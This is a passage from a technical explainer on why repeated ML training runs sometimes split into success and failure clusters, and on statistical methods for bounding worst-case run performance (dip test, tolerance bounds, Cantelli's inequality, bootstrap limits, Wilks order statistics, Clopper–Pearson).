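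Larger models were not always more likely to train successfully. In the counting task, successful runs became rarer and then more common as the models became wider, so average accuracy fell and then rose. The average accuracy among successful runs improved throughout.

Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used partial reinitialisation instead. They took models from the public Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training the whole model. They trained 80 such models on each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

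With 10% MMLU data, the training runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one with accuracy near 0% and the other at or above 25%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. With 5% MMLU data, most runs were near 0%. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

With a 10% share of MMLU data, the runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights did not split into groups, and all of them scored around 25% or higher. They did split when the share was lower. The larger model's size may not be the only reason for its result at 10%, because it trained for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two. A batch of 80 runs can also miss a rare failure. If 1% of runs failed, a batch of that size would contain no failures about 45% of the time.

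In their third experiment, they trained models to turn English statements into questions, and the runs agreed only on familiar data. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "will", to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". The training examples fitted both rules, so a model following either rule scored close to 100% on similar sentences.

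When the training data mostly favoured the correct rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models clustered around 70%. Tests on familiar sentences would not have revealed the runs that scored 0%.

### Whether the scoring method creates the groups

A harsh scoring rule can exaggerate small differences, making two models of fairly similar ability look like a success and a failure. Suppose a model must get all 40 digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time.

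Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. Loss is low when the model gives the correct digit a high probability and rises as that probability falls. For each problem they took the largest loss on any digit, and then averaged over all problems:

error(f) = (1/|X|) Σ_x max_i L_i(x),

where f is the model, X is the set of problems and L_i(x) is the loss on digit i of problem x. A small change in the model's probabilities changes this error only slightly, so there is no pass mark to push similar runs apart. The two groups remained. A failing run gave a very low probability to at least one correct digit in a typical problem, while a successful run gave every digit a fairly high one, and few runs lay between them.

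A continuous scale can still be steep enough to exaggerate small differences, so this check does not rule out every artefact of scoring. The language models give further support, because the distribution of loss on MMLU across the 0.5-billion-weight models also had more than one peak. In a statistical test, the probability of a single-peaked distribution producing this result was below 0.001. Even models that all had an accuracy near zero fell into separate groups by loss.

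The distribution of loss on general training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across 80 seeds. A single skill affects only a small part of ordinary text, which may be why failing to learn it barely changes the overall loss. Developers usually watch this overall loss during training, and it can look normal even when the model has not learned the skill at all.

### Why a run learns a skill or misses it

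Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, propose that a training run either learns the attention patterns a task needs or does not, and that the moment of learning is random. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's attention heads calculates how much information to take from each earlier token. These amounts form the head's attention pattern. To repeat a list of numbers, for example, a model needs one head that draws on the previous token and another that copies from the matching place in the first list.

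Baherwani and colleagues studied the Pythia family of language models, which includes PolyPythia, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, and the developers had saved the weights at 154 points in each run. The researchers looked for the first saved version that could complete a repeated list. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The point at which models succeeded varied between seeds but was earlier, on average, in larger models. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

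These results come from a single prompt. When tested on several copying prompts, seven of the ten largest models solved all of them. Even ten successes out of ten would not rule out a substantial failure rate, because if a quarter of all runs failed, ten successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

To find out whether attention patterns were the missing part, they compared the versions of the model saved just before and just after the jump. They gave both versions the same prompt, then replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier version with that head's pattern from the later version. They left everything else unchanged and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After testing every head this way, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This closed most of the gap between the two versions, which suggests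 that the earlier one lacked mainly the right attention patterns.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably makes the result look somewhat stronger. But the heads were not specific to one prompt. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets for two different copying prompts shared 23% of their heads on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

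A simpler task suggests why the timing is so unpredictable. The researchers gave small transformers 16 random bits and trained them to calculate, for each output, whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. A nearly correct attention pattern therefore improves the predictions very little. The models stalled for long periods and then improved in sudden steps, at times that varied with the seed. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct bits from the start, the models learned almost immediately.

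Randomness in when a run learns a pattern is enough to split the final scores into two groups. Suppose a run has a 2% chance of learning the pattern in every 1,000 steps, and training lasts 143,000 steps, as it does for Pythia. The share of runs that never learn it is 0.98^143, or about 5.6%. If a larger model has a 4% chance, the share falls to 0.3%. Real chances would change during training, but the example shows how failures can become rare and still be possible.

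Baherwani and colleagues studied only fairly elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights. Their mechanism does not obviously explain why a fine-tuned BERT diverges or why a distilled model stops before giving its answer. But scores may also fall into two groups in much larger models. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights that operates web pages. They trained it to click a particular search filter, an action the original model gave almost no probability. Two training runs with identical settings produced models that clicked correctly 5% and 86% of the time.

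### Checking a sample of runs

Plotting every run as a separate dot is the most useful check. A mean with an error bar hides gaps, and a smoothed curve through a few points can hide or invent a peak. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language models differed only in initial weights and data order. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was between 19.0 and 19.7 for five runs and 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 for the other three. A sorted list is enough to show that three runs went wrong, and that their scores are too spread out to form one tight failure cluster.

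A developer can then use the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether the scores fit a normal curve. For the ten invented accuracies from earlier, the lowest of which was 84%, W is 0.81 and the p-value is about 0.02, so the fit is poor. Without the 84, W rises to 0.94, which is normal for nine scores, so the poor result was due entirely to one moderately low run. If the 84 had been an 87, the test would not have detected a problem, even though the declared set in that example also contains five seeds that score below 50.

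The Shapiro–Wilk test also cannot distinguish skew from two groups. The dip test is designed for that. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, compare the sample with the closest distribution that has a single peak. Let F_n(x) be the share of runs that score x or less. For a distribution with one peak, the corresponding curve bends upwards before the peak and flattens after it. The dip is

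D = min_G max_x |F_n(x) − G(x)|,

where G ranges over all curves of this one-peaked shape. A large D means that no single peak fits well. To judge what counts as large, the test uses samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely. This is the hardest one-peaked case to tell from two peaks. A package for the statistical language R carries out the calculation, and R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* gives the alternative hypothesis as at least two peaks.

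*Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) explains that the dip expected by chance shrinks as the sample grows, so a D that is ordinary in a small sample can be striking in a large one. The paper therefore rescales D as (D − μ_N)/σ_N, where μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of the dip for uniform samples of size N. Very small samples remain unreliable because even rounding can change the test's result, and in very large samples trivial irregularities can become statistically significant.

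Sahu and Pandey's model illustrates the problem with small samples. The first five runs had success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.38 for five runs and 0.07 for ten. They reject a single peak based on the 0.07, but it does not meet the usual 5% standard. They also found that a mixture of two groups, centred near 0.09 and 0.80, fit the ten runs better than one group did.

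Such comparisons can find a false second group when the data are only skewed. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, tested several ways of detecting two groups on simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 values. A comparison between one and two normal curves, similar to Sahu and Pandey's, found two groups in nearly every sample. The dip test is less sensitive to skew. The ten runs make two groups likely but not certain.

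Rare groups are even harder to detect with the dip test. A small, tight group containing a share p of the runs produces a dip D of at most about p/2, however far it lies from the other runs. With 100 runs, D must reach about 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level. A group of five runs produces a D of only about 0.025, so the test would usually miss five runs at 45% accuracy beside 95 runs near 90%, though they would be obvious on a plot.

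No plot or test can reveal a group that the sample does not contain. A single failure could be an isolated accident, so a developer needs at least two to suspect a group. The table gives the chances of seeing one failure and of seeing two when runs fail independently.

| Share of runs that fail | At least one failure in 10 runs | At least two in 10 runs | At least one failure in 100 runs | At least two in 100 runs |
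|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 63% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 99% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ten runs will probably reveal a group that contains a fifth of all runs, but they have less than a one in ten chance of including at least two members of a group that contains 5%. Ten similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a process has no failure cluster, and a bound calculated from their mean and standard deviation can be far too high.

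A developer can also miss a group of low-scoring runs because of how they draw the training conditions. When Sahu and Pandey collected new data independently for each run, three of ten runs failed, with success rates below 0.10. When they instead drew different subsets from a single batch of data, none of 24 runs failed, because the subsets had too much in common to substitute for new data. If the failure rate had been 30% in both cases, the probability of seeing no failures in 24 runs would have been about 0.0002.

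When a few runs score far below the rest, the developer should examine them before deciding whether they belong together. Sumit and colleagues found that the model had stopped too early by reading its answers, since they could not tell the cause from its accuracy alone. Dodge and colleagues could often recognise a diverging run during its first pass through the data, which allows a developer to stop it early and save compute. The stopped run still counts as a failure of the process unless the declared conditions allow restarts.

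## Why bounds built from a mean and standard deviation fail

Researchers who repeat a training run often report only the mean score and the standard deviation. The usual methods for calculating a lower bound from those two numbers work when the scores follow a normal curve. They can fail badly when some runs fail and their scores form a low cluster, because successful runs can't be used to estimate how often training fails or how low the failed runs score.

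### The usual recipes

The simplest lower bound is the mean score minus k standard deviations. If the scores are normal and the developer knows the true mean and standard deviation, 0.13% of runs fall below the bound for k = 3. If the developer has to estimate both from ten runs, about 0.9% of future runs fall below it on average, roughly seven times as many.

Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual t-interval as

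x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where x̄ is the sample mean, s the sample standard deviation and n the number of runs. For ten runs and 95% confidence, t is 2.262. If the ten scores have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 1, the interval is 90 ± 0.72. This is an interval for the mean of the process, not a limit on single runs.

A variant of the formula gives a lower limit for the next run, x̄ − t·s·√(1 + 1/n). With t = 1.833 for a one-sided 95% limit, this is 88.1 in the same example. If the scores are normal, the next run exceeds this limit 95% of the time, averaged over all the batches the developer might have drawn. But the share of future runs that exceed the limit varies from batch to batch, and might be 99% for one batch and only 85% for another.

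A normal tolerance bound controls this variation between batches. It has the form x̄ − k·s, and it is correct if it lies at or below the true quantile μ − z·σ. Here μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation, and z is 1.645 for 95% coverage or 2.326 for 99%. Rearranging the condition x̄ − k·s ≤ μ − z·σ gives

[√n(x̄ − μ)/σ + √n·z] / (s/σ) ≤ k√n.

If the scores are normal, the left side follows a noncentral t distribution that depends only on n and z, so the developer can choose k to make the condition hold in 95% of batches. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) gives k as 2.911 for ten runs at 95% coverage and 3.981 at 99%. For 20 runs, the values are 2.396 and 3.295. The tolerance bound fully accounts for a small sample, but only if the scores are normal.

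### A process with a failure cluster

Suppose that 95% of runs succeed, with scores that follow a normal curve with mean 90 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% fail, with scores that follow a normal curve with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The mean of all runs is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5. If w is the share of failures, the variance of this mixture is

σ² = (1 − w)σ₁² + wσ₂² + w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

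where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the successes and the failures. The three terms are 0.95, 1.25 and 232.75, so σ is 15.3, and 99% of the variance comes from the distance between the groups.

The mean minus three standard deviations is 40.5. If scores followed a normal curve, 0.13% of runs would fall below this limit, but 5% do, nearly 40 times as many. This calculation uses the true mean and standard deviation, so the error is not due to a small sample. A normal curve can also overestimate the share of low scores. It would put 16% of runs below 71.2, the mean minus one standard deviation, but the actual share is again 5%, since almost no runs score between 40 and 85.

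The central limit theorem applies to the average of many runs, so it doesn't justify using a normal curve to bound the score of a single run. It states that the average of n independent scores from any distribution with finite variance becomes approximately normal as n grows. In the example, averages of 1,000 runs have a standard deviation of 15.3/√1,000, or about 0.5, so nearly all of them lie between 85 and 88. Each batch of 1,000 still contains about 50 runs that score near 20, and the lowest probably scores around 9. The average hides these failures, but the developer will release a single model, which could be one of them.

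Hoeffding's inequality is similar, but it holds for any number of runs. For independent scores between 0 and 100,

P(x̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/100²).

Setting the right side to 5% with n = 10 gives t = 38.7. If ten runs average 90, the mean of the process is therefore at least 51.3, with 95% confidence. The true mean is 86.5, so this bound holds. But it does not limit single runs, and one run in 20 scores below 51.3. With 1,000 runs, t falls to 3.9 and the bound on the mean rises to about 83, but the share of runs that fail stays the same.

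### Ten runs without a failure

A developer normally has only a sample of runs. By the same rule as for Kalai's simulated environments, the chance that n independent runs all miss a cluster of probability w is

(1 − w)^n.

If a fraction w of training runs fall in a cluster of failures, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − w)^n. For w = 0.05 and n = 10, this is about 60%. Ten runs are more likely than not to miss any cluster that contains less than 6.7% of runs. For small w, the chance is close to e^(−nw), so it depends mainly on nw, the expected number of failures among the n runs. When nw is one, the chance of seeing no failures is still about 37%.

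The normal tolerance bound depends heavily on how many failures the ten runs happen to include. The table gives typical results.

| Failures in ten runs | Probability | Sample mean | Sample standard deviation | Bound for 95% coverage | Bound for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90 | 1 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 83 | 22.2 | 18.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 7% | 76 | 29.6 | −10 | −42 |

In a batch without failures, the 95% bound is 87.1, and 94.8% of future runs score above it. This is close to the stated coverage only because the share of failures in this example happens to be 5%, the same share that the bound leaves out. The 99% bound is 86.0, but only about 95% of runs score above it, so about five times as many runs fall below it as the developer stated. The correct limit for 99% coverage is 15.8, about 70 points lower.

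Both bounds fall short of their stated coverage in nearly every batch without failures. Such batches make up 60% of the total, so the real confidence is about 40%, not 95%. More runs without a failure raise the bound because the factor k shrinks. Twenty runs all avoid failure 36% of the time, and the 99% bound is then typically 86.7.

A single failure can inflate the standard deviation so much that the bound lies below any possible score. For example, three distillation runs by Sumit and colleagues averaged 57.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 48.7 points. The mean minus two standard deviations is about −40%, which is useless as a lower bound on accuracy.

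The same study also shows how easy it is to trust a small batch of runs with no failures. One form of distillation introduced the larger model's influence only after four passes through the data. Its four runs scored between 79.3 and 85.6%, with a mean of 82.5% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The tolerance factor for four runs is 5.14, so the normal bound for 95% coverage is about 68%. But if this form of distillation collapsed in one run out of five, a batch of four would contain no collapses 41% of the time. It may well be more stable than the other forms, but four runs are weak evidence of that.

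Patterson and colleagues found a reinforcement learning case that closely matches the two-cluster example. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on PuddleWorld, a small simulated navigation task. About 5% of runs scored very low, and a batch of ten had roughly a 60% chance of containing none of these. In the batch they show, all ten runs did well, and four kinds of confidence interval for the mean, including the t-interval, lay entirely above the average of 250 runs.

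One interval did contain that average, but it covered most of the range of possible means. It was built with Bernstein's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. Patterson and colleagues found that 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation in this case, but a sample of that size has a 36% chance of missing a cluster that makes up 5% of runs.

Replacing the mean with a statistic less sensitive to extreme scores does not solve the problem. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the web-page model whose ten runs split into two groups, Sahu and Pandey consider the mean and standard deviation the wrong summary and report an interquartile mean of 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.81. This describes the middle of the distribution more reliably, but it discards the lowest scores, which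 matter most for a lower bound. Patterson and colleagues also object to discarding low scores. In a task with a cliff, a few of their DQN agents learned to jump off it every time, and leaving those agents out would hide a defect in the algorithm.

### Cantelli's inequality

A developer can avoid assuming a normal curve by using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

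P(X ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

Cantelli's inequality apparently goes back to work that Chebyshev published in 1874, according to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). To prove it, let Y = μ − X, which has mean zero and variance σ². For any u > 0, whenever Y is at least kσ, (Y + u)² is at least (kσ + u)². The average of (Y + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability that Y is at least kσ is at most (σ² + u²)/(kσ + u)². Setting u = σ/k minimizes this fraction, which simplifies to 1/(1 + k²).

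At most 5% of runs can score below the bound when 1/(1 + k²) = 0.05, which gives k = √19, or 4.36. In the example, the bound is 86.5 − 4.36 × 15.3, or 19.7. Only 2.4% of runs score below it, so the inequality holds.

The bound falls in the middle of the failure cluster because tightly clustered failures put a process close to the worst case that Cantelli's inequality has to allow for. Pinelis (2010) notes in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* that a distribution with only two possible values attains the inequality's limit exactly. If every success scored 90 and every failure 20, the mean would be 86.5, the standard deviation 15.26, and the bound exactly 20. No better bound can therefore hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

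A tighter limit holds if the distribution has a single peak. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) treats such cases. When k is at least about 1.3, the tighter limit is 4/9 of Cantelli's. For k = 3, this lowers the limit from 10% to 4.4%. In the example, 5% of runs lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the tighter limit fails. A developer has to rule out a second peak before using it.

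Cantelli's inequality gives weak bounds at high coverage. For 99% coverage, the bound must sit k = √99, or about 9.95, standard deviations below the mean. In the example, that puts it at −66, which is correct but uninformative because the score cannot be negative.

The other drawback is that the inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation. From ten successful runs, a developer would estimate a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 1, which implies that at most 1% of runs should score below 80. In fact, 5% do, because the estimates are wrong, although the inequality itself is still valid.

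Some versions of these inequalities use an estimated mean and standard deviation. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) describes one that Saw and colleagues derived in 1984, which bounds the probability that the next observation lies more than a given number of sample standard deviations from the sample mean. With n runs, this bound never drops below 1/(n + 1), or about 9% for ten runs, however large that number is.

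No limit set a fixed number of sample standard deviations below the mean of ten runs can guarantee, for every distribution, less than a 3.5% chance that the next run scores below it. Suppose one run in 11 fails and the rest all score almost exactly 90. The chance that ten runs succeed and the eleventh fails is (10/11)^10 × 1/11, or 3.5%. The standard deviation of the ten successes would then be close to zero, so the failed run could lie any number of standard deviations below their mean.

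### Resampling the observed scores

The bootstrap is another common way to avoid assuming a normal curve. The developer draws n scores at random from the n observed scores, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates a statistic from the new batch. The developer repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results to judge how uncertain the original statistic is. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) explains that the method works well for averages in many settings because a large sample usually resembles the population it came from.

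Resampling the observed scores does not work for the minimum, because no resampled batch can contain a score lower than the lowest observed one. If all ten runs in the example succeed, the lowest score would typically be about 88.5. Every batch resampled from those runs would then have a minimum of 88.5 or more, no matter how many are drawn, even though 40% of real batches of ten contain a run near 20.

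The bootstrap also fails for the minimum even when there is no failure cluster. With n runs, the chance that a resampled batch includes the lowest observed score is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 65% for ten runs and approaches 63% as n grows. Most resampled batches therefore have exactly the same minimum as the original. If the score is continuous, a new batch of real runs has zero chance of having exactly that minimum. Horowitz credits this example, stated for a maximum, to Bickel and Freedman's *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (1981). The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* prove that the mismatch persists however large the sample is.

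Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, measured how much this matters for neural networks. They studied the average best score among n runs, which is the same problem as the average worst score with the signs reversed. They fitted curves to real scores from text classifiers and drew 1,000 samples of 50 runs from those curves, so they knew the right answer. For the average best of 20 runs, 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the right answer only about 70% of the time. They also proved that the standard estimate is too low on average for the best score, which means it is too high on average for the worst score.

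Low quantiles are a little easier to estimate than the minimum, but in a small sample they still depend on very few scores. For this reason, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) advises against using the ordinary bootstrap for quantiles in small samples.

Some variants can produce lower values. In the parametric bootstrap, the developer fits a curve to the scores and draws new batches from it. If the curve is normal and all ten runs succeeded, the simulated scores will lie near 90 and the method will repeat the original mistake. In subsampling, the developer draws smaller batches without replacement and rescales the results. This works under weaker conditions than the bootstrap, but it still cannot reveal a group near 20 from ten scores near 90.

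In a Bayesian method, any information about unseen failures has to come from the prior, a distribution that the analyst chooses before seeing the scores. *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes* (Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó, 2025) combines a prior with the observed scores. If the prior counts as much as *a* runs and there are *n* observed runs, the prior has a weight of *a*/(*a* + *n*) in the estimated distribution. Suppose the prior counts as one run and puts 30% of its probability below 50. After ten runs that all score at least 50, the estimated share of runs below 50 is 0.30 × 1/11, or 2.7%. That figure may be sensible if similar systems have often failed, but it depends entirely on the prior.

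### A heavy tail and a failure cluster

Normal bounds can also fail when the scores form a single group with a heavy tail, meaning that very low scores are more common than a normal curve predicts. Choi and colleagues warn that tolerance intervals based on an assumed curve can be highly sensitive to choosing the wrong curve. Coakley and Gundersen note that when scores are heavily skewed, two teams may get different results from the same process even if neither makes a mistake. But a moderately heavy tail harms these bounds much less than a failure cluster does.

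The table compares a normal curve, a double exponential curve (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) and the two-cluster example. The first two each have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of runs below the limit | Normal curve | Double exponential curve | Two-cluster example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| 1% | 87.7 | 87.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.1% | 86.9 | 85.6 | 9.7 |

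With the double exponential curve, 0.7% of runs score below the bound of 87, about five times the 0.13% expected under the normal curve. These runs miss the bound by only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 67 points for the failed runs in the two-cluster example.

A developer can also learn more about failures from successful runs when the scores have a single heavy tail than when a gap separates failures from successes. A heavy tail is part of a continuous curve, so moderately low scores give some indication of how quickly lower ones become rare. With a gap, the scores of runs near 90 would look the same if the failures scored 60 or if there were no failures at all.

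A lower quantile can also change sharply when the failure rate changes slightly. In the example, the score below which 5% of runs fall would be 86.9 if 4.9% of runs failed, but 24.8 if 6% failed. A developer therefore has to know the failure rate precisely before stating a limit whose coverage is close to the success rate.

### When a normal bound is reasonable

When a score is the sum of many small, independent effects, its distribution tends to be nearly normal. For Picard's 10,000 image classifiers, a normal curve predicts a lowest score of about 89.1%, and the actual lowest score was 89.01%. For Jordan's 60,000 longer training runs, it predicts a gap of about 1.3 points between the best and worst scores, and the actual gap was 1.4. For processes like these, a normal bound is reasonable and needs far fewer runs than methods that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, such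 as those based on ranked scores.

A large earlier batch of runs from nearly the same process, with no second group of scores and no long lower tail, would be good evidence for using a normal bound. The earlier batch supports the assumption of a normal shape, and ten new runs can then show whether the mean or standard deviation has shifted. This evidence is weaker after a change of task, model size or training method, because any of these can introduce failures that the earlier runs did not have.

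Limits on the possible scores can also make these bounds fail. A normal curve with a mean of 99.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points would put 16% of runs above 100% accuracy, which is impossible, so scores close to a ceiling tend to have a longer tail below. A cap on bad scores can hide failures. Patterson and colleagues trained agents on Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, and compared different limits on the length of each attempt. With a limit of 200 steps, a permanently stuck agent looked only slightly worse than a slow one, and the variance was much lower than with a limit of 10,000.

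If a developer can reliably recognise failed runs, it is often better to treat them separately, applying the normal bound only to successful runs and a second limit to the share of failures. If at least 99% of successful runs score above 86 and at most a share f of runs fail, then at least 0.99(1 − f) of all runs score above 86. With f = 5%, that is 94%. The developer can get the limit on f by counting failures, without assuming anything about how low they score. Either limit could be wrong, so the developer can set each at 97.5% confidence to have 95% confidence in the combined statement.

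## Bounds that assume no particular distribution

A developer can count the runs that fall below a limit, or rank runs by score, without knowing the shape of the outcome distribution. The lowest of n scores is a valid limit for some share of future runs whether the scores follow a normal curve, have a heavy tail or fall into two groups.

### The lowest of n runs

Let q be the p-quantile, the score below which a share p of training runs falls. One run scores q or more with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, so the lowest score lies below q with probability

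1 − (1 − p)^n.

Whenever the lowest score lies below q, at least a share 1 − p of future runs will score above it. The expression is therefore the confidence of a tolerance bound with coverage 1 − p. Confidence of 95% requires (1 − p)^n to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table gives the smallest n that satisfies this and the larger n needed if the developer reports the second- or third-lowest score as the limit.

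| Coverage, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, lowest score | Runs needed, second-lowest | Runs needed, third-lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Most developers have a fixed number of runs and want to know what they can claim from them. At 95% confidence, the coverage of the lowest score, meaning the share of future runs that will match or exceed it, is at least 0.05^(1/n). This is 37% for three runs, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 86% for twenty. The invented classifier's lowest accuracy in ten runs was 84%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 74% of future runs will reach 84%. This claim is modest, but it remains correct even with a failure cluster, as in the two-cluster example, where the normal bound for 99% coverage usually failed.

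The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the general method in 1941, and *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a table of sample sizes, credits it to him. Nuclear engineers use the method to set safety limits from computer simulations of reactors. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, it became popular among them because it is simple and fits well into existing regulation.

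Wilks assumed a continuous distribution, in which two runs never have exactly the same score. Accuracy on a fixed test can only take certain values, such as 90.01% or 90.02%, so runs can tie. Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, proved that ties can only raise the confidence if the claim is about runs scoring at or above the limit. The same run counts therefore work for rounded and tied scores.

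Fewer runs are enough for a claim about the next run alone. Suppose the n old runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the runs doesn't change the probability of any set of results. Each of the n + 1 runs is then equally likely to be the lowest, so the next run scores below all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). That is 9% after ten runs and 5% after 19. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and it is the basis of a family of methods called conformal prediction. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) adapts its quantile bound from these methods. But the 5% is an average over batches of old runs, like the t-based limit for the next run. With 59 runs, there is at most a 5% chance of a batch in which more than 5% of future runs score below the lowest.

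### Using the second-lowest score

The lowest score varies a lot from one batch to another. Lee, a reactor safety researcher at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, simulated the method repeatedly and found that a limit set by the most extreme value fluctuated by as much as the whole uncertainty it was meant to describe. Lee recommends setting the limit with a less extreme value in the ranking.

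The limit also tends to be lower than necessary. On average, only 1 in 60 future runs, or 1.7%, scores below the lowest of 59, although the claim allows 5%. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) likewise found that limits from 59 simulations tend to be substantially too cautious. Using the second-lowest of 93 runs as the limit raises the average to 2.1%, and using the third-lowest of 124 raises it to 2.4%. These options require 34 or 65 more training runs, but the limit is steadier and usually a little higher.

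A sizeable cluster of failures usually remains visible after the lowest score is set aside. If 5% of runs fail, a batch of 93 contains at least two failures about 95% of the time, in which case the second-lowest score is also a failure.

The developer has to choose the rank before seeing the scores, because afterwards they may be tempted to discard low scores until the limit looks good. Discarding scores also lowers the confidence in the limit, and it is easy to underestimate by how much. Chen and Zhou give an example with 8,000 samples and a limit that at most 0.1% of outcomes may exceed. They state that ignoring the 100 most extreme samples lowers the confidence only from 99.966% to 99.951%. Their formula actually gives a confidence of practically zero, because only about eight of the 8,000 samples should lie beyond the true 0.1% limit.

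### Pass or fail

Sometimes the developer has a pass mark and needs to know only how often training will miss it. Suppose that k of n independent runs fail. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the highest failure rate f that would still produce k or fewer failures at least 5% of the time:

f_U = max{ f : Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) f^i (1 − f)^(n−i) ≥ 0.05 },

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The limit f_U is too low only if the batch has unusually few failures for the true rate, and this happens at most 5% of the time.

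With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − f)^n ≥ 0.05, the same calculation as for the lowest score. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred passes out of a hundred give a limit of about 3%. The rule is slightly cautious for small batches, giving 30% for ten passes out of ten when the exact limit is 26%. Without further assumptions, a developer cannot use n passes to show that the failure rate is well below 3/n.

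Each observed failure raises the limit considerably.

| Failures observed | Upper limit, 10 runs | Upper limit, 30 runs | Upper limit, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 39% | 15% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 61% | 24% | 7.6% |

When Sahu and Pandey collected new data for each run of their web-page model, three of ten runs failed. The natural estimate of the failure rate is 30%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most 61%.

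Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, applied a limit closely related to this one to a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They tested it with unfamiliar objects on the table. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when none of the other objects was red, and in 4 of 50 when one was. For the 38 successes, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of 64.0% on the success rate, and their method gave 64.1%. One trained robot made all the attempts, so the limit applies to that robot's later attempts. To make a claim about retraining, the developer would have to train 50 robots and count how many met a pass mark.

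The 2024 paper's method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the limit. This makes the confidence exactly 95%, where Clopper–Pearson usually gives somewhat more, and no other valid limit is tighter on average. But two people who both observe 38 successes can then report different limits, which is awkward when others are supposed to check the claim. The paper also shows how to choose the number of attempts in advance by calculating how far the limit will fall below the true rate on average. For 50 attempts, this average shortfall can be up to 11.8 percentage points.

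### Tolerance intervals for reinforcement learning

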